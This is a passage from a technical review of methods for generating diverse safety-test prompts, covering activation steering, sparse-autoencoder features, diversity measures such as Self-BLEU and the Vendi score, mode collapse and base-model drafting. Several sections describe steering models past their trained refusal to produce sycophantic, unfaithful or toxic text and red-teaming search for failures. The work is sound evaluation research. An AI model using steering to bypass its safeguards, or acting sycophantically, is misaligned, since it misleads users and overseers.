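Guidance starts from log p_u and adds w times the difference between the log-probabilities from two runs. Activation steering similarly adds a multiple of a difference between activations, before the model computes its output probabilities. It computes this difference once, in advance, and adds it at every token, so it takes less compute than guidance but is less able to adapt to the sentence in progress.

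The usual recipe has four steps.

1. Collect N pairs of texts, one with the attribute (x⁺) and one without (x⁻).
2. Run the generator on each text and record its activations h at a chosen layer and position.
3. Subtract the activations within each pair and average the differences, which gives the steering vector v.
4. While the generator writes, add v to its activations, multiplied by a steering strength λ.

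v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)), then h ← h + λv

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an example with three shows why averaging matters. Suppose the activations in the first pair differ by (2, 0, −1) and those in the second by (1, 0, 1). The mean difference is (1.5, 0, 0). The first number remains because it changed in the same direction in both pairs, while the third cancels out because its changes were specific to each pair. With λ = 2, the generator's activations shift by (3, 0, 0).

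To give prompts in the medication suite an anxious tone, the evaluator would write perhaps a hundred pairs of helpline questions. In one pair, the anxious question might be "Oh god, I gave her two spoons instead of one, what do I do??" and the neutral one "I gave her two spoons instead of one. What should I do?" Both concern the same medicine and the same mistake. Averaging across the pairs removes accidental differences but keeps any that recur. If every anxious text is also shorter than its partner, the vector will make the prompts shorter as well as more anxious.

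How well a steering vector works depends on where its activations are read. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the source of the activations, on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered the models' answers towards ordinary topics, moods and styles, refusals, and readable nonsense. Activations from the last token of an instruction, just before the model answers, gave an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for activations averaged over finished answers that already showed the behaviour. Each figure is the best over a range of layers and steering strengths. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text already showing the behaviour is a less effective source.

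For user prompts, this suggests recording the activations at the marker that opens the user's turn, after a system prompt describing anxious callers. The strongest source in the study combined an instruction, three complete examples and an unfinished sentence that stopped just before the behaviour. For the helpline, the unfinished sentence might be "I gave her two spoons and I'm". Ye and colleagues got a cleaner signal by subtracting the activations that the unfinished sentence produces on its own, which removes the effects that don't depend on tone.

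Steering strength has no common unit, so a value that works in one study may not work in another. Some methods first scale the steering vector to length 1, others keep its original length, and activations are larger in some models than in others. Published strengths therefore range from 0.1 to several hundred, and the evaluator has to search for a good value for each generator, layer and attribute.

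### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder gives the evaluator vectors without any pairs of texts. It is a small separate network with two parts. An encoder turns a model's activation x into a very long list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the few active features to approximate x. Training penalises both the approximation error and the number of features in use. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as baseball or legal language. Researchers usually have a language model label them by reading the texts that activate each one.

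To steer with a feature, the evaluator sets its value to a chosen number α and leaves the rest of the activation as it was. If z_f is the feature's current value and d_f the decoder's vector for it, the new activation is

x + (α − z_f) d_f

This method is activation steering with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. An evaluator with a large list of labelled features could look up "medication" or "anxiety" and start steering immediately, provided the list includes the attribute she wants and its label is accurate.

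Features can also guide generation without steering. *Less is Enough* (2026) describes a way to fill gaps in a data set. The procedure lists the features that appear in a reference set but not in the current set, and a generator writes candidate texts from each missing feature's description. The next instruction includes one candidate that activates the feature strongly and one that barely activates it, as a good and a bad example. The procedure then adds only new texts that strongly activate the feature to the set. Because the generator receives only text, it could be a commercial model while the autoencoder runs on an open one.

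### Steering compared with plain prompting

*AXBENCH*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), is the largest comparison of steering with simply prompting the model. They tested 500 concepts, with about 144 training examples each, on two of Google's Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method was used to make a model bring a concept into its answers to general instructions. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. For every steering method, they chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

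| Method | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector learned by training) | 0.543 |
| Mean difference of activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting clearly scored highest, at about four times the score of the simple mean difference that most steering studies use. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored 1.07 with 9 billion parameters, compared with about 0.7 with 2 billion, while the mean difference hardly changed. Both models are small and old by now, but better instruction-following should help prompting more than steering. Raising the steering strength did not let any steering method catch up, because each one made the model follow instructions less well.

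The benchmark resembles the evaluator's problem. Its concepts are like the topics of test prompts, and her generator must also follow an instruction, such as "write a helpline question", while being pushed towards a topic, such as missed doses. For topics she can name, naming the topic in the instruction will therefore probably work better than using a vector.

Wu and colleagues found that the mean difference is more useful for detecting concepts than for steering. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mean difference reached 0.942, slightly ahead of a language model asked to rate the texts (0.929). An evaluator could therefore use her anxiety vector to check whether finished prompts sound anxious, even if she never steers with it. However, a classifier that only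 counted words reached 0.914, so the synthetic test texts probably contained obvious clues, and real helpline questions may be harder to sort.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders because its labels were poor. They labelled features with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question by topic. They matched features to tags by how reliably a feature was active in posts with that tag, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned a steering strength for each. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from the original benchmark. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels and stayed ahead of feature steering.

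Jørgensen and Hansen's selection procedure limits how far an evaluator can rely on their results. They test only features that already match some common tag very well, whereas an evaluator starts with twenty topics and needs a feature for each. There is no guarantee that "splitting tablets" has one. They also consider prompting an unfair comparison, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. That objection is fair if the aim is to learn what autoencoders reveal about a model's workings, but it doesn't matter to someone who wants a test suite. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in production.

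### Steered data for training safety detectors

Steering has compared better with prompting when developers have trained models to avoid the wanted text. Developers need examples of unsafe answers to train detectors, but well-trained models seldom produce them. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could produce examples of four faults: unfaithfulness to a supplied document, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, as generators.

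For each fault they took 128 pairs of faulty and acceptable examples, matched at random, and recorded the activations at the last token of the input. They extracted the steering vector in four ways:

- the mean difference
- the mean difference scaled to length 1
- the weights of a logistic regression that separates faulty from acceptable examples
- recursive feature machines, a more elaborate way to learn the separating direction

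The researchers added the vector at every layer, at the newest token of each step, with ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. For each combination of fault, model, method and strength, they generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 100 prompts. One model judged how strongly the answers showed the fault, another judged how coherent they were, and several text statistics measured how much the answers differed from one another.

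Stronger steering produced more of the fault and less coherent text, as earlier studies had found. It also made the answers more alike in seven of the eight combinations of fault and model, with correlations between strength and variety as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the smaller model. The variety of vocabulary within a single answer fell much less, so a reader checking answers one at a time could miss the problem. With stronger steering, answers mostly became shorter on the 7-billion-parameter model and longer on the 32-billion-parameter one.

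The smaller model steered better. It scored significantly higher than the larger one on a combined measure of success, coherence and variety in 8 of 16 combinations of fault and method, and significantly lower in only 2. This suggests that a stronger generator is not always preferable, although Deshpande and colleagues tested a single model family and used the same steering strengths for both sizes.

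They then trained detectors by replacing the real faulty answers in each training set with steered ones from the smaller model and fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to recognise the fault. They tested each detector on real examples. Using seven steering strengths from 0.4 up gave 28 runs per fault. They compared these detectors with one trained on the same generator's answers to adversarial prompts. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

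| Fault | Real examples | Prompted examples | Best steered run | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered run beat prompting on three of the four faults, but only 29 of the 112 runs in the table beat prompting. Deshpande and colleagues added 24 runs that steered a single layer, all on unfaithfulness, the fault on which steering already worked best, and 12 of those beat prompting. That brings the total to 41 of 136 runs, or 30%.

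The figure of three in four also favors steering because it compares the best of 28 runs with a single prompted run. A practitioner would have to choose a run before seeing the test results, for instance by its validation score. With that rule, steering still wins on unfaithfulness and sycophancy in the published scores, but on hallucination it scores 0.9884 on the test against 0.9892 for prompting. That difference is negligible, as is steering's win on hallucination in the table. The evidence for steering therefore rests on two faults, and it is much stronger for unfaithfulness than for sycophancy.

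Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the strength that gives the highest harmonic mean of success, coherence and variety. Choosing the runs with the most pronounced faults worked badly, since the judge's score for the fault correlated negatively with the detector's quality on sycophancy and unfaithfulness. The harmonic mean correlated positively with the detector's AUROC for every fault, but never above 0.49. In the single-layer runs, the correlation was stronger, at 0.62 to 0.65. With 28 runs per fault, these estimates are rough, so they can help rule out poor settings but not identify the best one.

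### A case where steering raised variety

Steering can also increase variety. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, used it to write training texts for sentiment and topic classifiers in 11 languages, several of which have little written material online, such as Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese. They generated the texts with two Gemma 2 and two Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 to 70 billion parameters, and built two steering vectors for each language.

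The language vector is the mean activation on texts in the target language minus the mean on texts in the other ten languages. The quality vector is computed from pairs of texts, each made up of a human-written original and a copy that a translation model has translated into another language and back. This round trip leaves the meaning largely intact but makes the wording more mechanical, so subtracting the copies' mean activation from the originals' gives a vector that points from machine-like towards human writing.

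Cegin and colleagues steered a single early, middle or late layer of the network at a time and fine-tuned a small classifier on each resulting data set. They used validation data to choose one of four steering strengths for each setting. Steering raised the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 100, by an average of 1.7 to 4.6 points over unsteered prompts without examples, depending on the model, layer and vector. The average gain over prompts that already contained examples in the target language was 0.7 to 3.0 points. Results varied widely by language, from a loss of 3.4 points for Amharic in one setting to a gain of 13.6 for Slovak in another. Steering at early layers also made the texts more diverse.

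The difference between the vectors may explain why that last result seems to conflict with the fall in variety on OLMo 2. A sycophancy vector steers every answer towards one behaviour, while a quality vector steers the text towards human writing in general and away from the generator's habitual phrasing, which may be what makes its output repetitive. Steering strength probably matters too. When Cegin and colleagues set it too high on the Llama models, the output was repetitive or empty. If this explanation is right, steering towards "anxious" should make an evaluator's prompts more alike, while steering towards real helpline calls could make them more varied.

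The quality vector is easy to adapt to test prompts. The evaluator could take 200 real helpline questions, have the generator rewrite each one in its own words while keeping the content, and use the mean difference between originals and rewrites. She could add this vector while keeping her usual instructions, since steering in the language study helped even when prompts already included examples.

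### From steered answers to steered prompts

No published study seems to have used steering to write safety test prompts. The results above come from models writing answers or training texts, and some apply to test prompts better than others.

Steering's advantage over prompting may not carry over to most attributes. Chat models have learned to avoid sycophantic and unfaithful answers, so they resist requests for them, and a steering vector can bypass that resistance. They have not been trained to avoid writing a question about a missed dose or using a worried tone. For attributes like these, the benchmark results are a better guide, and prompting did better there. Steering might help more with harmful requests that a chat model declines to write, but the toxicity result is discouraging, because developers train models to avoid toxic text and still no steered run beat prompting on it.

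The loss of coherence would do more harm in a test suite than in a training set. A detector can still learn from a thousand examples if fifty are garbled, but each garbled test prompt wastes a cell of the grid or, worse, produces a failure because the target couldn't understand the question.

The closest evidence on prompts comes from *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make simulated users behave less like assistants. Models playing users tend to write long, formal, well-explained messages and to cooperate until the task is finished, even when instructed to act as someone else.

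Jeong and colleagues built a vector for the user's role itself. They had Qwen 3.5 9B, an open chat model, write two reflections on each of 720 real chatbot conversations, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. The conversations were spread evenly over 24 kinds of task. The vector is the mean difference between the activations at the first token of each reflection. Because both reflections in a pair concern the same conversation, its topic should cancel out in the subtraction. To steer, they scaled the vector relative to the activation's length, so a strength of 0.3 makes it 30% as long as the activation it is added to.

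The model then wrote an opening request for each of 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, with no instruction to sound like a user. A judge model rated the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. Unsteered requests averaged 1.51. Steering at layer 11 with strength 0.3 raised this to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The steered requests also scored higher than those the same model wrote when instructed to write like a user. Steering worked only in a narrow band around layers 11 to 13. Averaged over all layers, the score at strength 0.3 was 2.01.

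Steering thus beat an instruction at writing like a user, a style that people find hard to describe. However, the scale is narrow because all three ratings are higher for short, casual messages, so a vector that mainly shortened the text would also score well.

In a harder test, the model played a confused student talking to a mathematics tutor, and judges compared its messages with those of real students. Steering at strength 0.3 raised overall similarity from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. The gain came from writing style, and the way the simulated student interacted with the tutor was no closer to the real one. Detailed instructions without steering scored much higher, at 3.50. They combined a profile of the particular student, the length of the real messages and a step of written reasoning.

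Strong steering also exaggerated some behaviours. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages and made mistakes in 10%. The unsteered model was near these rates, at 39% and 13%, but steering at strength 0.3 raised them to 57% and 25%. Steering did bring the rate of misunderstandings closer to the real students' 22%, raising it from 4% to 19%. Using a single strength for every message and user evidently corrects some habits while exaggerating others.

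The most worrying result for the medication suite is that strong steering made simulated students less like the individuals they were meant to imitate. When the instructions described a student's writing style, steering at strength 0.3 lowered similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20. When they described how the student interacted, a strength of 0.1 raised the score slightly, from 3.19 to 3.24, but 0.3 lowered it to 2.97. Jeong and colleagues also had a judge rank conversations by how clearly they showed an assigned trait, and the most strongly steered version came last most often. A general user vector would probably make the parent, the old man and the nursing student sound less like an assistant, but also more alike.

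The pharmacist's sorting test would detect this. If he can match 40 of 50 questions to the 80-year-old man before steering and only 30 afterwards, the vector has weakened the suite's control over the type of user, however natural the questions sound. The evaluator could lower the strength or build a separate vector for each type of user. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a specific persona needs its own, narrower vector.

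## What makes a set of test prompts diverse

Strong steering can make prompts sound more natural and, at the same time, more alike. To measure what she loses, an evaluator first has to decide what she means by "diverse". The word can refer to four properties of a test suite:

- *Wording within a prompt:* how many different words a single prompt uses.
- *Difference between prompts:* how far the prompts in a set lie from one another, in wording or in meaning.
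- *Coverage:* the share of the intended topics, styles and types of user that the set reaches.
- *Variety of behaviour:* how many different things the target does in response, and in particular how many different ways it fails.

"Diversity" on its own normally means how much the prompts differ from each other. A suite can do well on any of these properties and badly on another, as these versions of the medication suite show.

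| High | Low | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording within a prompt | Difference between prompts | One rambling question that hardly repeats a word, copied 100 times |
| Coverage | Wording within a prompt | One question for each of the 200 pairs of topic and user, all from flustered callers who say everything twice |
| Wording within a prompt | Variety of behaviour | A hundred eloquent letters to which the target always replies "ask your pharmacist" |
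| Difference between prompts | Coverage | A hundred questions about missed doses, each with a different drug and caller, and none on the other 19 topics |
| Difference between prompts, in wording | Variety of behaviour | A hundred paraphrases of "Can I take two tablets to make up for the one I missed?" |
| Coverage | Variety of behaviour | A question for every pair of topic and user, where all the unsafe answers come from confusing micrograms with milligrams |

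The paraphrases cause the most trouble in practice, because the cheapest measures of diversity reward them.

### Measures that count words

The type-token ratio measures how varied the wording is within one prompt by dividing the number of distinct words by the total number of words. It falls as prompts get longer, since words such as "the" and "I" repeat.

N-gram diversity applies the same idea to a whole set. It is the number of distinct n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, divided by the total number. For example, "Can I take two tonight" and "Can I take it tomorrow" contain eight two-word runs in total. "Can I" and "I take" each occur twice, so six runs are distinct and the diversity is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. This ratio also falls as the set grows, so it's only fair to compare sets with about the same number of words.

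Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU takes the shares of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in some reference texts, combines them in a geometric mean and lowers the result for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each prompt with all the others as references, then averages:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all the other prompts)

A high value means that the prompts share many phrases. Larger sets give each prompt more references to match, so a suite of 1,000 will usually score higher than a suite of 100 from the same generator. Short prompts, such as helpline questions, tend to lower the score because two of them seldom share four words in a row. The score then depends heavily on how the software treats zeros.

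Compression measures repetition without requiring a choice of n. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a lower ratio means more repetition. If 12,000 bytes of prompts shrink to 4,000, the ratio is 0.33.

The gzip compression ratio is biased by length. Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated phrases with references to earlier copies, and a longer file has more earlier text to match. A long set therefore looks more repetitive than a short one from the same generator. Gzip also adds at least 18 bytes to every file, so a single short question can be larger after compression. It searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 300 questions of 100 characters each, so it misses a duplicate 400 questions back. An evaluator can limit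 these faults by cutting every set to the same number of bytes, shuffling the prompts and averaging the ratio over several shuffles.

None of these measures accounts for meaning, so all of them would rate the hundred paraphrases as varied. TroubleLLM's lower Self-BLEU, for example, is evidence of more varied phrasing but not of more varied requests.

### Measures based on embeddings

An embedding model turns texts into vectors and places those with similar meanings close together, even if they share few words. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity. The most common embedding-based measure of diversity is mean pairwise distance, the average cosine distance over all pairs of prompts.

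Friedman and Dieng (2022) show in *The Vendi Score* that the average pairwise distance between prompts becomes less sensitive as a set gets more varied. Suppose a suite consists of m equal groups, where prompts in the same group are identical and prompts in different groups have nothing in common. If the average includes each prompt's zero distance to itself, it equals 1 − 1/m. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

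Their alternative, the Vendi score, estimates how many completely different prompts a set is worth. It takes three steps.

1. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of prompts, with 1 for each prompt paired with itself.
2. Divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1. Prompts that resemble one another contribute to the same large eigenvalue, while unrelated prompts each get their own.
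3. Take the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy, which is high when they are about equal and low when a few of them make up most of the total.

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose a set has four prompts. Two are the same question about a missed dose, and two are the same question about splitting tablets. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Dividing the similarity matrix by 4 gives each pair a 2 × 2 block in which every entry is ¼. Multiplying that block by the vector (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so its eigenvalues are ½ and 0. The whole matrix has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. Counting 0 log 0 as 0, the entropy is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2. The score is exp(log 2) = 2, which matches the number of different questions in the set.

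For comparison, a set of four prompts that all have a similarity of ⅓ to one another has eigenvalues of ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙. The table also gives two other distance measures.

| Measure | Two identical pairs | Four equally different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 3.46 |
| Chamfer distance (mean distance to the nearest other prompt) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spanning-tree length (the shortest set of links that joins all prompts) | 1 | 2 |

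Mean pairwise distance doesn't distinguish the two sets. Chamfer distance does, but it is too sensitive to duplicates. A suite of 500 different questions, each included twice, would also score 0.

The Vendi score has faults too. It reflects how evenly prompts are spread, so 90 copies of one question and 10 of an unrelated one count as only 1.38 prompts, and adding a rare topic hardly changes the score even if the target fails on that topic. Random strings score high because they don't resemble each other, so Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the score with a measure of quality. Above all, the score depends on the similarity function. Most embedding models treat "My daughter weighs 15 kg" and "My daughter weighs 51 kg" as nearly the same sentence, so a filter that removes near-duplicates might delete one of them, even though the safe dose differs greatly.

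Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (how many topics there are), balance (how evenly the texts are spread over them) and disparity (how unrelated the topics are). For each component, they built series of five data sets in which only that component changed, for example with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Each data set had 10,000 items, either simulated points or sentences from Wikipedia.

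Six measures ranked all three components almost perfectly on the simulated points, but none did on real sentences. Graph entropy, which computes an entropy from a network linking the texts, had the highest average rank correlation on real sentences, at 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Chamfer distance reached 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. The correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half what it had been on the simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They recommend graph entropy as a general choice, and Chamfer distance or spanning-tree length for variety.

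The result also depends on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance measured variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. A model trained to represent style could not measure variety of topic, so an evaluator who cares about both style and topic needs two embedding models and two scores. The benchmark is also easier than her problem in one respect, because its topics came from at least ten separate domains of Wikipedia, while her twenty topics all concern medicines. But she has labels, so if someone has checked them, she can count topics and types of user directly and use embeddings only to measure variety within each cell of the grid.

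### Why chat models repeat themselves

Generated prompts often score poorly on these measures because developers have trained the generator to be an assistant. Base models learn to predict all kinds of text, so their probabilities are spread over many ways of writing. Assistant training concentrates those probabilities on a few, an effect known as mode collapse. Repetitive prompts waste tests and can also increase self-bias, the advantage a model gains on tests it wrote itself.

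Human preferences are part of the cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *typicality bias*, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text to novel text. Models learn this bias when they are trained on the raters' preferences. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training objectives put too much weight on a narrow set of preferred answers.

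The mathematics of a common objective shows how a mild preference can become an extreme one. Suppose training maximises a reward r(x) for each text x, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original probabilities p₀(x). The ideal solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

If two openings for a helpline question are equally likely at first, and raters like one only somewhat better, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, then with β = 0.1 the better-rated opening becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

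Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of output diversity across the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured the mean embedding distance between answers. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

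| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and it lost most of its diversity during that training. The Instruct version learned from more sources and lost less at that stage. However, it started from the fine-tuned Think model, which makes the two harder to compare. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the diversity.

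The answers lost variety in meaning but not in wording. Averaged over tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 different answers out of 16 to about 1.8, while a measure of distinct n-grams held steady or rose. In story writing, the Think version's n-gram measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An evaluator who checked only Self-BLEU or n-gram diversity might have concluded that assistant training made the stories more varied.

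These measurements are of answers, which can become more alike because fewer of them are wrong. On one coding task, only 38% of the fall in diversity remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone, so most of it came from eliminating mistakes. But there is no single correct way to ask about a missed dose, so writing test prompts is probably more like writing stories. In that task, the base model's 16 attempts were as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, and the trained models' attempts were as varied as about 2.6. A judge model preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so an evaluator who reads prompts one by one could easily choose the less varied generator.

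Asking a chat model to choose at random does not make its prompts diverse. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked for a uniform choice gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks, the gap between the favourite and its rival was more than 14 in log-probability, which makes the favourite over a million times as likely. Temperature, the usual setting for making output more random, divides that gap, but even at a very high temperature of 2, a gap of 14 becomes 7 and the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. The evaluator should therefore draw the topic and type of user with ordinary random-number software and put them in the instruction. A grid also works, as does Rainbow Teaming's archive, which holds one prompt per cell.

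Verbalized sampling, another workaround, instructs the chat model to give several candidates with a probability for each, and software then draws from that list. It may add little to asking for many candidates at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how much of the range of possible answers each instruction covered. GPT-4o reached 92.8% with a plain request for up to 100 answers and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with verbalized sampling.

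### Drafting with a base model

If assistant training causes the collapse, an evaluator with open weights can use the base model instead. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) did this to produce training data. A base model sees three examples and writes a new one, then a chat model improves each draft separately without changing its theme. One draft was a school mathematics problem about 45 pupils and a bus with 23 seats. Its answer was one bus, with the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The chat model added that the school might have no van and corrected the answer to two buses.

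An initial comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B measured the average similarity among the texts each model wrote, where lower similarity means more diversity.

| Task | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails (spam or legitimate) | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.421 | 0.313 |
| Predicting the output of programs | 0.389 | 0.468 |

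The base model was more diverse on three of the four tasks, even though its temperature was lower. On the fourth, it kept copying phrases from the examples. Prompting GPT-4o for variety generally didn't make it as diverse as the base model. It did match the base model on mathematics (0.308) when told to write as different personas, but Zhu and colleagues found that the variety came mostly from decorative details in the problems, not from the mathematics. The medication suite could have the same problem if ten types of user all asked the same question.

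The chat model's edits barely changed how similar the drafts were. To test whether the data was useful, Zhu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 1,000 generated mathematics problems and tested it on 500 real ones. Before this training, the model solved 21.8% of the real problems.

| Source of the 1,000 training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama chat model alone | 17.8% |
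| Llama chat model, edited by the Llama chat model | 25.4% |
| Llama base model, edited by the Llama chat model | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 22.4% |
| Llama chat model, edited by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Llama base model, edited by GPT-4o | 35.8% |
| Real problems written by people | 26.6% |

The reported gain of 101% compares 35.8% with 17.8%, so it includes the effect of switching to a stronger editor. With the same editor, replacing the chat model's drafts with the base model's added 4.4 points in one case and 5.0 in the other. With 500 test problems, the standard error of a difference is almost 3 points, so neither gain is conclusive alone, though both are positive and similar in size. Editing alone added 7.6 points to the Llama chat model's result. BARE also did no better than the chat model alone on two other tasks when Llama 70B did the editing.

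BARE's advantage shrinks as the pool of examples grows. When the chat model alone drew its three examples from a pool of about 100 real problems, it did about as well as BARE. An evaluator with three real helpline questions would therefore probably gain more from a base model than one with 200, who may gain little.

BARE has not been tried on safety prompts, and its editing step would need changing. Zhu and colleagues told the chat model to remove ambiguity and correct errors, but ambiguity can be part of a safety test. "Forgot my tablet, do I take two?" doesn't name the drug, and the test is partly whether the target asks for the name. A chat model might also soften a harmful request or refuse to edit it. For a test suite, the chat model should probably only repair text that makes no sense and remove leftovers from the examples.

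### Listing the features a set lacks

Evaluators normally measure coverage against their own list of attributes, so they can't notice gaps in categories they never thought of. *Less is Enough* (February 2026) introduced Feature Activation Coverage, which takes the list from a sparse autoencoder instead. It needs a seed set (the data to be improved) and a much larger reference collection from the same field.

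1. Run every text in both sets through an open model and its autoencoder, and record the highest value that each feature reaches in each text. A feature counts as present if this value exceeds a threshold.
2. Have a language model read the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly and decide whether the feature matters for the task. For toxicity, it kept a feature that responds to questions about robbery and dropped one that responds to the word "According".
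3. Divide the number of relevant features in the seed set by the number in the reference collection. If the collection has 40 relevant features and the seed set has 28 of them, the coverage is 0.7.
4. Have a generator write texts for each missing feature, using the contrasting pair of examples described earlier, and keep those that activate the feature most strongly.

The main test was toxicity detection, in which a fine-tuned model recognises harmful user queries. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 100, which is higher when the model ranks harmful queries above harmless ones. Fine-tuning on data from this procedure raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 38.97 to 62.60, compared with 49.59 for the full human-labelled data set and 58.83 for the best rival method of generating data. The 3.77-point gap between the two generation methods is smaller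 than the reported spread of either result (4.41 and 3.80).

*Less is Enough* also reports a separate experiment with the same model, task and baseline, in which the procedure's data scored only 49.12, about the same as the human data set. The gain could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 24 points. In that experiment, data built from Llama's features also raised the scores of Mistral (from 27.66 to 47.23) and Qwen 2 (from 51.44 to 68.20), so the missing features were not specific to Llama.

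On the other tasks, the procedure raised accuracy at predicting which answers people prefer from 62.90% to 76.22%, compared with 71.21% using the full human data set. On general instruction-following, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 1.80% to 21.26%. Using 2,000 texts gave about the same win rate as using 300,000 from *Magpie*.

Feature coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the toxicity score, while ordinary measures of wording and embedding distance correlated with it only weakly. Covering more of the missing features helped more than writing extra texts for the same features. This is good evidence that feature coverage matters for training data, but test suites are meant to expose failures, and nobody has shown that suites with higher feature coverage expose more of them.

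The toxicity texts are at least close to safety prompts, since they are user queries with harmful intent, such as a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour. If the method were applied to the medication suite, it might show that no caller mentions pregnancy, provided that pregnancy appears in the reference collection and the autoencoder has a feature for it. But a feature counts as covered after a single prompt, so the measure doesn't show how evenly the prompts are spread across features.

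### Whether diverse tests expose more failures

Sorokin and colleagues built a search tool that found fewer failures but more kinds of failure when it rewarded distance from earlier failures. Of the two versions with this reward, one replaced weak candidates at random and the other chose replacements far from the failures already found. In the safety tests, the tool ran for two hours against each of six chat models, with Dolphin 3, an open model, writing the prompts.

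To count kinds of failure, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods, embedded each prompt together with its answer, and clustered the embeddings. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and recorded the share of clusters each sample covered. The failure counts below are averages over the six targets.

| Method | Failures found | Clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
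| Search for failures only | 207 | 50% |
| Diversified search, random replacements | 115 | 60% |
| Diversified search, distant replacements | 120 | 58% |
| ASTRAL's grid | 82 | 48% |
| Combinatorial testing | 83 | 61% |
| Random sampling | 77 | 65% |

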